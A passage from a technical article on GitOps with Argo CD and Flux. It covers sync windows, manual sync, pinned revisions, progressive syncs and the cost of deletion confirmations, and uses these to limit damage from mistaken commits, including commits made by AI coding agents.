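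Neither script detects a change that starts outside Git, such as the deletion of a ConfigMap whose values Flux inserts into the manifests after building them. Only a check in the cluster can catch that. An admission rule can refuse to delete a protected type, but Kubernetes evaluates each deletion request separately, so the rule can't apply a threshold of 20 deletions. In Argo CD, a hook that runs before each sync could count the deletions, but its manifest is rendered with all the others, so a broken template might remove the check along with the objects it should protect.

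As a last resort, Config Sync users can stop the sync after a bad commit gets through. Google Cloud's *Stop and resume syncing configs* recommends this when somebody commits a "syntactically valid but incorrect config". Like suspending Flux, this depends on a person noticing in time.

### Human review as a check

Many teams rely on reviewers to catch mistakes that the software allows, but reviewers have less time for each change as agents write more of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

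The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share with an automated review rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

For the same author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. The reviewers were short of time. At a company like this one, about a third of changes would reach the cluster without a person looking at them.

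He and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Merge rates stayed roughly flat and the share of reverts declined slightly, but He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintainability. If one of the nearly 200,000 pull requests deleted a database, the revert rate wouldn't visibly change. The study also covers only one company, which had an unusually generous AI budget, and doesn't report infrastructure changes separately.

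Open-source projects show even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations and developers working on AI, where the human review rate was typically lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These studies don't measure missed mistakes either. Many open-source maintainers also work alone, so the figures may not apply to a company that requires an approval.

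Reviewers also increasingly use AI to read changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the tool is given only the source diff, it may describe the change from `databaseEnabled` to `dbEnabled` as a harmless rename, so the team should give it the rendered diff too.

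The team can save reviewers' time by requiring a second person's approval only for commits that the deletion check blocks. The script can list the removed objects at the top of the pull request, where even a tired reviewer is likely to notice an entry such as `PersistentVolumeClaim shop/db-data`.

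## Sync windows, manual sync and staged rollout

A wrong commit that passes every check on its pull request usually reaches the cluster within minutes. A team can lengthen that delay to give people time to find the mistake. Argo CD's built-in tool for this is the sync window, a scheduled period during which Argo CD allows or blocks syncs.

### Allow and deny windows

According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, each window has a kind (`allow` or `deny`), a start time, a duration and a selection of Applications. The start time is in cron format, with fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, `0 10 * * 1-5` means 10:00 from Monday to Friday. The time zone is UTC unless the window specifies another, according to Argo CD's *argocd proj windows add Command Reference*.

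Three rules decide whether an Application can sync:

- If no window selects the Application, it can sync at any time.
- If any allow window selects it, it can sync only while an allow window is open.
- If a deny window that selects it is open, it can't sync, even if an allow window is open too.

Under the second rule, adding the first allow window to an Application restricts when it can sync. A one-hour daily window blocks syncs for the other 23 hours.

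A window can select Applications by name, destination cluster or destination Namespace, with wildcards. By default, an Application needs to match only one of these. For example, a window that lists both the Application `shop` and the cluster `in-cluster` applies to every Application on that cluster in the same project. Argo CD 3.0.0 added an option that requires all the criteria to match.

Sync windows belong to an AppProject, so they can differ between groups of Applications. Argo CD has no switch that pauses every sync. When a customer asked for one, Red Hat suggested putting a window in a global project that other projects can inherit from, but the customer replied that this was unworkable.

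### Three commits to the shop

The Application `shop` is in the project `default`. The team could save these two windows in a file called `windows.yaml`:

```yaml
spec:
  syncWindows:
  - kind: allow
    schedule: '0 10 * * 1-5'
    duration: 6h
    timeZone: Europe/Amsterdam
    applications:
    - shop
    manualSync: true
  - kind: deny
    schedule: '0 12 * * 5'
    duration: 4h
    timeZone: Europe/Amsterdam
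    applications:
    - shop
    manualSync: true
```

This command adds them to the project, replacing any windows it already has:

```
kubectl patch appproject default -n argocd --type merge --patch-file windows.yaml
```

The shop can now sync automatically on weekdays from 10:00 to 16:00, except on Friday afternoons. The mkdev tutorial *Argo CD Self-Heal, Sync Windows and Diffing* instead permits syncs only at night. Syncing at night spares customers a planned interruption, but syncing during office hours is better for catching an agent's mistakes because people are there to see them.

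At 01:00 on Tuesday, an agent's commit removes `database-claim.yaml` from `main`. The sync window is closed, but Argo CD still compares Git with the cluster and marks the Application OutOfSync within minutes. It doesn't start a sync, so `db-data` remains.

At 08:30 a colleague sees the status, runs `argocd app diff shop`, finds that the next sync would delete the claim, and reverts the commit. The desired state matches the cluster again, so there is nothing to delete at 10:00. With default polling and no sync window, the colleague would have had at most three minutes to catch the mistake.

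On Friday at 13:00 the team finds that the website charges some customers twice, and merges a new image version for the Deployment `web`. The deny window is open, so auto-sync wouldn't apply the fix until Monday at 10:00. Because both windows have `manualSync: true`, an engineer can apply it at once:

```
argocd app diff shop
argocd app sync shop --resource apps:Deployment:web
```

The `--resource` option limits the sync to one object. Without it, the sync would also apply every other change merged since noon. Argo CD's source code shows that a partial sync like this skips hooks and adds no entry to the history that rollback uses.

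In the source code, any sync counts as manual for this exception unless Argo CD marked it as automated. An agent with permission to start syncs can therefore bypass both windows, as the engineer did. Leaving out `manualSync` prevents this, but in an emergency someone with permission to edit the project would first have to run `argocd proj windows enable-manual-sync`.

### What a closed window blocks

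| Event while the window is closed | Does the window stop it? |
|---|---|
| A new commit arrives | Yes |
| Self-healing finds drift | Yes |
| A person starts a sync | Only if the window lacks `manualSync: true` |
| A sync is already running | Yes, unless the window permits overrun |
| Somebody deletes the Application | Probably not |

Argo CD treats self-healing as an automatic sync, so a closed window blocks it too. If someone deletes the Deployment `web` by hand on Friday at 12:05, it stays missing until Monday unless someone syncs it manually. The closed window also prevents self-healing from undoing a manual repair over the weekend.

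If a sync is still running when the window closes, Argo CD holds it with the message "Sync operation blocked by sync window" and later continues with the commit it started with. Suppose a sync begins at 15:58 and the window closes at 16:00, before the pruning step that `PruneLast` has put at the end. A colleague who reverts the commit that evening also has to run `argocd app terminate-op shop`, as with a sync that is waiting for approval. In the source code, the window check comes before the termination step, so the operation may stay on the dashboard until morning, but it should then end without deleting anything more. Closing the window doesn't cancel deletion requests that Argo CD has already sent to Kubernetes.

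With `syncOverrun: true`, an automatic sync that has already started can finish after a deny window opens or an allow window ends. The option must be set on the deny window in the first case, and on the allow window in the second if no deny window is open. If several windows apply, all of them need it. It is probably worth setting, since a half-finished deployment can leave the website incompatible with its configuration overnight. The option appears to be recent, because the sample windows in Argo CD's documentation for version 3.2.1 don't include it.

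The documentation describes windows only as a control on syncs, and deleting an Application isn't a sync, so a team should assume that windows won't delay the deletion. In an app-of-apps setup, a window on the parent delays the sync that would prune the child Application, but a window on the child alone doesn't.

A sync window can prolong an outage when an ApplicationSet reads directory names. If an agent renames `apps/shop` to `apps/store` at 01:00, the shop's workloads are deleted during the night, but a window that selects all Applications stops `store` from syncing until 10:00. Without the window, the website would be back within minutes.

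### When the window opens

At 10:00 Argo CD applies whatever is on `main`, whether or not anybody has looked at it. A window changes only when Argo CD syncs a commit, not how strictly it checks it. If the colleague hadn't looked on Tuesday morning, Argo CD would have deleted the claim at 10:00 instead of 01:00. Engineers would have been at their desks, but more customers would have been shopping.

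The shop's sync windows allow automatic syncs for 26 of the 168 hours in a week. If an agent's commits arrive evenly around the clock, about 85% of them will wait for a window to open. But if people merge the agent's pull requests during office hours, many will take effect as quickly as before.

Waiting also combines changes, because Argo CD syncs directly to the newest commit. Everything merged between Friday noon and Monday at 10:00 arrives in one sync. If that includes 30 harmless edits and one deleted claim, the deletion is harder to spot in the combined diff, and a failure is harder to trace to its cause. All Applications with the same window also sync at the same minute. If the blog's window opened at 10:00 and the shop's at 13:00, a mistake in a shared file would show up on the blog first.

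A check should therefore run during the delay. A script could compare `main` with the live state at 09:00 and send the on-call engineer a list of the objects the next sync would delete. If the list includes a protected type such as a PersistentVolumeClaim, the script could also turn off auto-sync until somebody approves the list.

### Other ways to hold back a change

| Method | What it delays | What it lets through | Who can override it |
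|---|---|---|---|
| Sync window | New commits and self-healing outside the permitted hours | Everything on `main` once it opens | Whoever can edit the AppProject or, with `manualSync: true`, start a sync |
| Manual sync | Every commit, and self-healing | Whatever a person syncs | Whoever can start a sync or edit the Application |
| Pinned revision | Every commit after the pin | Self-healing to the pinned version | Whoever can edit the Application or move the tag |
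| Argo CD progressive sync | Later groups of Applications | Every change to the first group, and probably most pruning in the others | Whoever can edit the ApplicationSet or start a sync |
| Suspended Flux Kustomization | New commits and drift correction | Everything on the branch once it resumes | Whoever can edit the Kustomization |
| Suspended Flux GitRepository | New commits | Drift correction to the last commit fetched | Whoever can edit the GitRepository |

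In Argo CD, none of these methods reliably prevents the deletion of a whole Application. Preventing it still requires the settings on the parent or the ApplicationSet.

Who can edit a sync window matters as much as who can edit the application it applies to. Cattage, a tool for clusters that several teams share, lets each team declare its own sync windows as objects in its Namespace, so nobody needs rights over the AppProject. But if a team keeps the manifest for such an object in a directory the agent can edit, the agent can remove the window along with everything else there.

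### Manual sync for production

A team can leave `automated` out of the production Application, so that a commit reaches the cluster only when somebody starts a sync. The main difference from a sync window is that the old version keeps running if everyone forgets about the change, whereas a window lets the change through in the morning. A manual sync also doesn't delete objects missing from Git unless the person selects the prune option.

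With manual sync, however, the old version may keep running for too long. Security fixes wait with everything else, and nothing repairs the cluster automatically at night. Changes also pile up without a deadline, so the person who finally syncs may face a month of them. If that person always ticks "prune" without reading the diff, manual sync only delays what auto-sync would have done.

### Pinning production to a reviewed revision

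The shop's Application reads the branch `main`, so its desired state changes with every merge. The team can instead point it at one commit:

```yaml
  source:
    repoURL: <address of the Git repository>
    targetRevision: <full commit hash>
    path: shop
```

A deletion on `main` then has no effect on the shop until somebody changes the hash. Auto-sync and self-healing can both stay on, and they restore the pinned version if someone deletes the Deployment by hand. This is an advantage over a closed window or manual sync, which turn off that repair.

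Moving the pin applies all the changes between the old and new commits at once, so the deletion check should compare the manifests rendered from those two commits. A pin gives no protection if the agent can edit the Application's manifest. If the Application comes from an ApplicationSet, the generator also needs a fixed revision. Otherwise, it still reads the directory names on `main`.

A Git tag such as `shop-v41` is easier to read than a hash, but anyone with permission can move it to another commit, so the Git server should forbid the agent from changing tags. Red Hat's *Argo CD reverts the manual changes made to the resource on cluster* also records a fault with annotated tags, which Git stores as separate objects. When an Application was pinned to one, Argo CD reverted manual changes even with `selfHeal: false`. A fix now makes Argo CD respect the setting.

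A team that also wants fixed hours for changes can enforce them before a change reaches production's desired state. GitOps Promoter's *Scheduled Commit Status Controller* uses a calendar to allow or block promoting a change from one environment to the next. Self-healing should continue in production while a promotion is blocked, because production's desired state hasn't changed.

### Staged rollout with progressive syncs

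A company with many clusters can roll out a change to a few of them first. Argo CD's *Progressive Syncs* describes the RollingSync strategy, in which an ApplicationSet sorts its Applications into groups by label and syncs one group at a time. All the Applications in a group must be healthy before the next group starts. The `maxUpdate` field limits how many sync at once within a group. With 20 production clusters and `maxUpdate: 10%`, Argo CD updates two at a time. If each pair takes three minutes, the last pair starts after 27 minutes.

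The health check is good at catching a new version that crashes but much worse at catching a missing file. After Argo CD prunes the Deployment `web`, the remaining objects can all be healthy, so the Application should pass and the rollout should continue to the next cluster. A group can also pass without a successful sync, because by default Argo CD counts an Application as healthy once it has been pending for 300 seconds.

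Argo CD recommends hooks for more advanced checks, such as smoke tests. For the shop, a Job that loads the website after each sync would fail if `web` was gone. The Job's manifest should be somewhere the agent can't edit. The groups also have to read the same files, because if each cluster has its own directory and the agent deletes a file only from production's, syncing the test cluster gives no warning.

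A team can require a manual step between two groups of Applications by setting `maxUpdate: 0` on the second group. According to Argo CD's documentation, no Application in that group then updates until somebody syncs it by hand. Red Hat's *Using Progressive Sync in OpenShift GitOps* instead describes zero as updating one Application at a time. Argo CD's account is more likely to be right because its worked example depends on the manual step, but the difference is large enough to justify a test.

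RollingSync turns off auto-sync in the generated Applications and starts the syncs itself. According to Argo CD, sync windows apply to these syncs as if a user had pressed the Sync button. Taken literally, this means a window with `manualSync: true` wouldn't block a rolling sync at night.

If an agent's commit removes 20 Applications from the generator's list, Argo CD by default deletes them all at once, even with RollingSync. The setting `deletionOrder: Reverse` deletes them group by group, starting with the last group, which is useful for shutting down programs that depend on one another. After a mistake, it is the worst order if production comes last in the rollout, because production is then deleted first. The order may not hold if somebody deletes the ApplicationSet itself. Red Hat's *Avoid cascade deletion when DeletionOrder set as Reverse for Progressive Sync* explains that Kubernetes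 can mark every Application for deletion before the ApplicationSet controller responds.

Progressive syncs aren't yet stable. Argo CD introduced them as alpha in version 2.6, and its page on progressive syncs still labels them alpha. However, Argo CD's *Feature Maturity* lists them as beta, and the changelog in *argoproj/argo-cd v3.4.0-rc7* dates the promotion to version 3.3.0. Argo CD advises against relying on alpha or beta features in production. Red Hat has offered progressive syncs as a Technology Preview since OpenShift GitOps 1.8.0 and doesn't recommend them for production either.

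### Scheduled reconciliation in Flux

Flux's Kustomization has an `interval` but no field for permitted hours. Setting `interval: 24h` slows drift correction but doesn't limit changes to once a day, because Flux still handles a new revision immediately. A longer interval on the GitRepository delays new commits, but a webhook bypasses it, and it doesn't tie syncs to particular hours.

Suspending the Kustomization, the emergency measure, stops new commits and drift correction together. For a planned delay, suspending the GitRepository is probably better. Flux then fetches no new commits, while the Kustomization should keep correcting drift against the last one it fetched. A scheduled job could run the first of these commands at 16:00 and the second at 10:00:

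```
flux suspend source git infra
flux resume source git infra
```

Everything else that reads the same GitRepository waits too, including urgent fixes to other programs. The schedule also depends on both commands running. If the morning job fails, the shop keeps running yesterday's version, and somebody will probably ask why a change hasn't arrived. If the afternoon job fails, Flux applies the night's commits as they come in, so the team especially needs an alert for that job.

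## Automatic convergence against containment of mistakes

A closed sync window, a suspended Kustomization and an unanswered confirmation all leave the cluster different from Git for a while, which is what GitOps is supposed to prevent. A supporter of full automation would turn on auto-sync, pruning and self-healing everywhere and correct mistakes by reverting commits. The case for this rests on four premises:

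1. Git holds the intended state.
2. Drift does harm, so software should remove it without waiting for a person.
3. People forget to clean up, so software should delete what Git no longer declares.
4. If a commit is wrong, a revert restores everything.

All four mostly hold for the shop's website, but the fourth fails for its database. Automatic deletion is hard to defend for anything a revert can't restore.

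### Git as the intended state

Octopus Deploy's *State of GitOps report* (2025) states the first premise, that the configuration in version control reflects the intended state, and argues that software should therefore bring the system into line automatically. A team can largely make the premise true by agreeing to send every change through Git, but that agreement only covers changes people mean to make. If an agent loses `database-claim.yaml` while merging files and commits the result, Git holds a configuration that nobody intended.

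As Davineni points out, people also record their intent in a repository's YAML comments and key order, but the controller uses neither. A comment above `db-data` such as "billing still reads this" might stop a careful reviewer, but it doesn't affect pruning and is deleted along with the file.

Sometimes the running system is right and the files are out of date. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) presents NSync, an AI system that works in the opposite direction from Argo CD. When someone changes cloud infrastructure through a web console, NSync finds the change in the records of calls to the cloud provider and patches the Terraform files to match. Its accuracy was 0.97 on 372 test cases, but the researchers generated those cases, so the result doesn't show how often real drift is worth keeping. NSync can also copy mistakes from the running system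 into the code. If someone accidentally deletes a disk in the console, an accurate patch would presumably remove it from the Terraform files too.

### Drift and manual repairs

Octopus Deploy argues for self-healing mostly as a way to change habits. Developers who are used to adding database columns by hand find it hard to stop, but they learn to go through version control when the software overwrites their changes. If the software only flags a manual change for review, the system stays in the wrong state for longer and people keep making fixes that never reach Git.

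During an outage, though, the drift may be a deliberate fix. Octopus Deploy gives the example of an engineer who raises a replica count by hand during an incident, and attributes the need for this to a slow process for making changes through Git. It recommends preparing two commits together, one that makes the change and one that reverses it, and holding back the second until the incident is over. This is good advice if a colleague can approve a commit within minutes. It is less convincing when only one person is on call overnight, and it doesn't help if the Git server is down.

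The OpenGitOps principles are less strict than this. They require software agents only to "attempt to apply the desired state". The *GitOps Glossary v1.0.0*, which accompanies the principles, defines "continuous" to mean that reconciliation keeps happening, not that it must be instantaneous. The glossary also allows for an agent that alerts people when it can't reach the desired state. So a controller that applies updates by itself but waits for approval before deleting a database arguably still follows all four principles.

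### Leftover objects

People forget to clean up. Even nastacio, who wrote about preventing deletions, agrees that the more resources a team manages strictly from Git, the less it has to tidy by hand. nastacio also calls Argo CD's default of not pruning an "unusual deviation" from having a single source of truth.

The premise is stronger for Flux than for Argo CD, which at least keeps showing a leftover object as OutOfSync.

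The harm from a forgotten Deployment grows over weeks, and somebody can remove it at any time, but wrongly deleting a claim can do all its damage at once. An object with a short manifest can also represent a large resource. nastacio's examples include an entire Kubernetes cluster and an S3 bucket (a unit of Amazon's cloud storage) with terabytes of audit logs. Deleting the Kubernetes object for the bucket can delete the bucket and its logs.

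An Argo CD team could get most of the benefit of pruning from a monthly clean-up in which a person reads the list of leftover resources and then runs one sync with pruning.

### What a revert restores

Many teams adopt GitOps partly because they expect to undo mistakes easily. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Argo CD and Flux, received 220 responses to its survey *Learning on the job as GitOps goes mainstream* (2023), and 53% gave easier rollbacks as a reason. Reverting the commit is enough to undo a bad value such as `replicas: 0`.

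Reverting the agent's commit restores the declaration of `db-data` but none of the customers' orders. Garfield and Rigby (2021) explain in *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* that the desired state doesn't generally include "persistent application data such as database contents".

The same post also points out that the desired state isn't properly versioned if a manifest refers to an image by a tag such as `latest`, because the tag can later point to a different image. A revert then restores the text of the manifest but not necessarily the version of the website that was running.

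Practitioners are also cautious about this premise. Only 52% of Octopus Deploy's respondents agreed that GitOps lets them recreate their application from version control, though the figure was 70% among those whose practice came closest to Octopus Deploy's model. Recovery took about 10 minutes for the staging cluster, 11 minutes in the outage of 29 June 2026, and almost six hours at InfluxData, where a revert alone wouldn't have restored the data.

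### Combinations of the three settings

Argo CD's auto-sync, pruning and self-healing settings can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations, but the four with auto-sync off behave alike. The table compares three events in the shop. In the first, an agent wrongly deletes `web-deployment.yaml`. In the second, it commits `replicas: 0` for the Deployment `web`. In the third, an engineer repairs the second mistake by manually scaling the Deployment back to three replicas, without correcting Git.

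| Configuration | Wrongly deleted file | Bad value | Manual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, auto-sync off | The Deployment stays until a person syncs with pruning | Has no effect until a person syncs | Lasts until a person syncs |
| Argo CD, auto-sync only | The Deployment stays | Takes effect | Lasts until the next commit |
| Argo CD, auto-sync and pruning | Argo CD deletes the Deployment | Takes effect | Lasts until the next commit |
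| Argo CD, auto-sync and self-healing | The Deployment stays | Takes effect | Argo CD undoes it, usually within seconds |
| Argo CD, all three | Argo CD deletes the Deployment | Takes effect | Argo CD undoes it, usually within seconds |
| Flux, `prune: false` | The Deployment stays | Takes effect | Flux undoes it at the next interval |
| Flux, `prune: true` | Flux deletes the Deployment | Takes effect | Flux undoes it at the next interval |
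| Flux, suspended | The Deployment stays until Flux resumes | Has no effect until Flux resumes | Lasts until Flux resumes |

For these events, pruning changes only the first column and self-healing changes only the last, so a team can decide on each separately, although sample configurations often turn on both. Every configuration that applies commits automatically also applies a bad value.

Auto-sync with self-healing but without pruning is probably the best starting point for a team that hasn't yet worked out which of its objects hold data. Updates and repairs stay automatic, but losing a file from Git doesn't delete anything in that Application. The drawbacks are that objects removed from Git stay in the cluster, and engineers have to suspend reconciliation before they repair anything there.

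### What surveys show about adoption

Octopus Deploy's survey, with 660 responses, has the most detailed figures. If somebody changed a running application by hand, 35% of respondents said their system would roll back the change automatically, and 18% said it would flag the change for human review. Among respondents, 38% applied new commits automatically, 25% applied them by hand, 8% made their changes entirely by hand, and 29% used a mixture.

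These are shares of everyone Octopus Deploy surveyed, not just Argo CD or Flux users. It invited people at every stage of adoption, including some whose organisations didn't claim to practise GitOps. Only 50% of respondents used Argo CD and 11% used Flux. Automatic sync and self-healing are probably more common among Argo CD users.

*Argo CD 2025 User Survey Results* (Dergilev, 2025) covers 185 responses from that group and calls self-healing "widely used", but gives no percentage. CNCF's summary of the same survey (2025) lists auto-sync among the features users singled out. None of these reports gives a figure for pruning, so we don't know how many production clusters would delete the shop's website after the agent's commit.

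Octopus Deploy also found that teams with fuller GitOps adoption delivered software better and had somewhat better reliability. Teams get a higher adoption score for rolling back manual changes automatically than for flagging them. This is weak evidence for turning on pruning, though, because the results are correlations between self-reported answers, the six practices behind the score don't include pruning separately, and Octopus Deploy sells GitOps products. In its list of hazards, Octopus Deploy warns that a simple commit could delete critical production resources, and it recommends protecting those resources, previewing changes and requiring approval.

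In CNCF's 2023 survey, 46% named reluctance to hand control to automation as a challenge, which the survey classifies as a cultural obstacle. That reluctance seems sensible when the automation can delete a database.

### When a confirmation is worth its cost

Asking a person to confirm each deletion costs time on every intended deletion and saves something only on the mistaken ones. It pays when

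```
n × k  <  m × c × H
```

Here *n* is the number of intended deletions in a year, *k* the effort of confirming one, *m* the number of mistaken deletions, *c* the share of those that the approver catches, and *H* the average harm each would have done. Measuring *k* and *H* in hours of staff time keeps the two sides comparable, but requires converting lost sales into hours too.

The figures in this example are invented. A company makes 500 intended deletions and 2 mistaken ones a year. Confirming each takes 5 minutes, for a total of about 42 hours. Approvers catch 80% of mistakes, so they prevent 1.6 a year on average. Confirmation is worthwhile if each prevented mistake would have caused more than about 26 hours of harm. Losing a Deployment that a revert restores in 15 minutes may well cause less harm than that, but losing the orders database would almost certainly cause more.

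The company could instead require confirmation only for the 20 deletions a year that involve stateful objects, which hold data. This would take 100 minutes a year. If both mistakes are among these deletions, confirmation saves time overall if each mistake would take more than about an hour to fix.

| Deletions that need confirmation | Time per year | Mistakes among them | Harm per mistake at which confirmation pays |
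|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 42 hours | 2 | 26 hours |
| The 20 stateful ones | 1.7 hours | 2 | 1 hour |
| The 20 stateful ones | 1.7 hours | 1 | 2.1 hours |
| The other 480 | 40 hours | 1 | 50 hours |

The assumption that both mistakes involve stateful objects is generous, but the conclusion holds with only one such mistake a year, since the threshold is still about two hours. The last row is the better argument against confirming everything, because a mistake among the replaceable objects would have to take up more than a working week for confirmation to be worthwhile.

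An ordinary organisation can reach 500 deletions a year. According to CNCF's 2025 summary, 42% of respondents ran more than 500 Applications on one Argo CD instance, and at that size one deletion per Application per year is enough.

The 5-minute estimate may be too low for Argo CD, where an unanswered confirmation also holds up other changes in the same sync. The estimate is too high in another respect, because one approval covers the whole sync. If the 500 deletions arrive in 100 syncs, approving them takes about 8 hours and the threshold falls to about 5. But an approver will probably catch fewer mistakes when a sync deletes five objects and the message names only one.

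Averages also don't show the worst case. A small shop might go out of business if it lost its order history, so it could reasonably require confirmations that aren't worthwhile under the formula, much as people buy insurance.

### How agents change the numbers

Agents produce more commits, and so probably more deletions, both intended and mistaken. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to about three times their earlier number. The next table applies that factor to the invented example, again with confirmation for every deletion:

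| Situation | *n* | *m* | *c* | Harm per mistake at which confirmation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 500 | 2 | 80% | 26 hours |
| Three times the deletions and mistakes | 1,500 | 6 | 80% | 26 hours |
| The same, but approvers catch half as many mistakes | 1,500 | 6 | 40% | 52 hours |
| The same, but the mistake rate doubles | 1,500 | 12 | 80% | 13 hours |
| Both changes together | 1,500 | 12 | 40% | 26 hours |

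Volume alone doesn't change the threshold, although it raises the time spent confirming from 42 to 125 hours. The threshold depends on whether agents' mistake rate rises faster than people's attention falls, and there are no measurements of either for deletions in GitOps repositories.

Approvers will probably become less attentive. With 1,500 deletions and 6 mistakes a year, an approver gets about six requests every working day, and only about one in 250 is wrong. After a few weeks of correct requests, approving them becomes a habit. With 20 stateful deletions and 2 mistakes a year, a request arrives every two or three weeks and one in eleven is wrong, so approvers are far more likely to read each one.

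Argo CD's design proposal for the `confirm` options says approval should be "as painless as possible" and shouldn't require users to understand Argo CD's internals. That lowers *k*, but an easy-to-press button may also lower *c*. The proposal also calls for a notification listing the resources that need approval, which could help approvers catch more mistakes with little extra effort.

Careless approvals can look good under the break-even rule. Suppose approvers spend 30 seconds on each of the 1,500 requests and catch 10% of the 6 mistakes. The threshold drops to about 21 hours, lower than with careful review, because the confirmations take so little time. But more than five of the six mistakes still get through, compared with about one when approvers catch 80%. A team should therefore consider both the threshold and the number of mistakes that remain. It could measure *c* on a test cluster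 by adding a few deliberately wrong deletions to the queue.

### Separate rules for each type of resource

Because the costs and benefits simply add up, a team can apply the break-even rule to each type of object separately. For the shop and similar systems, that leads to automatic updates for nearly everything and automatic deletion only for what a revert can rebuild:

| Resource | Updates | Deletion | Reason |
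|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, Service | Automatic | Automatic | A revert recreates them |
| StatefulSet | Automatic | After confirmation | The data may survive, but the database goes down |
| PersistentVolumeClaim | Automatic | By hand for the only database, otherwise after confirmation | A revert usually creates an empty volume |
| Namespace, custom resource definition | Automatic | After confirmation | Kubernetes deletes other objects with them |
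| Object that represents cloud storage | Automatic | By hand | The data is outside the cluster |

For the last row, nastacio points out that some vendors have their own protection. One example is the deletion policy in Crossplane, a program that manages cloud resources through Kubernetes objects.

In Argo CD, the simplest way to combine these rules is to put the database in its own Application, `shop-data`, with this policy:

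```yaml
  syncPolicy:
    automated:
      prune: true
      selfHeal: true
    syncOptions:
    - Prune=confirm
    - Delete=confirm
```

The Application `shop` keeps automatic pruning for the website, and a deletion waiting for approval in `shop-data` doesn't delay the website's security fixes. `namespace.yaml` belongs in `shop-data` too, because deleting the Namespace also deletes the claim. This setup requires moving the database's files between Applications, so the team should first turn pruning off and follow the same steps as for any other move.

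The team could also keep a single Application, set `Prune=confirm` for all of it, and exempt the website's objects. But the examples in Argo CD's documentation show only the values `false` and `confirm`, so the team should test whether `Prune=true` on the Deployment restores automatic pruning.

nastacio mentions a third method, setting the policy for a whole type of resource on the Argo CD server. Argo CD's page on sync options mentions a server-wide setting only for skipping validation, so this needs a test as well.

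Flux has no option that waits for confirmation. The closest equivalent is a separate Kustomization for the database with `prune: false`. Flux then applies updates automatically, and a person deletes obsolete objects with kubectl. Finding and checking each object takes longer than pressing a button, but at 15 minutes each, 20 deletions a year take only 5 hours. In the invented example, this still saves time overall if a mistake takes up more than about three hours.
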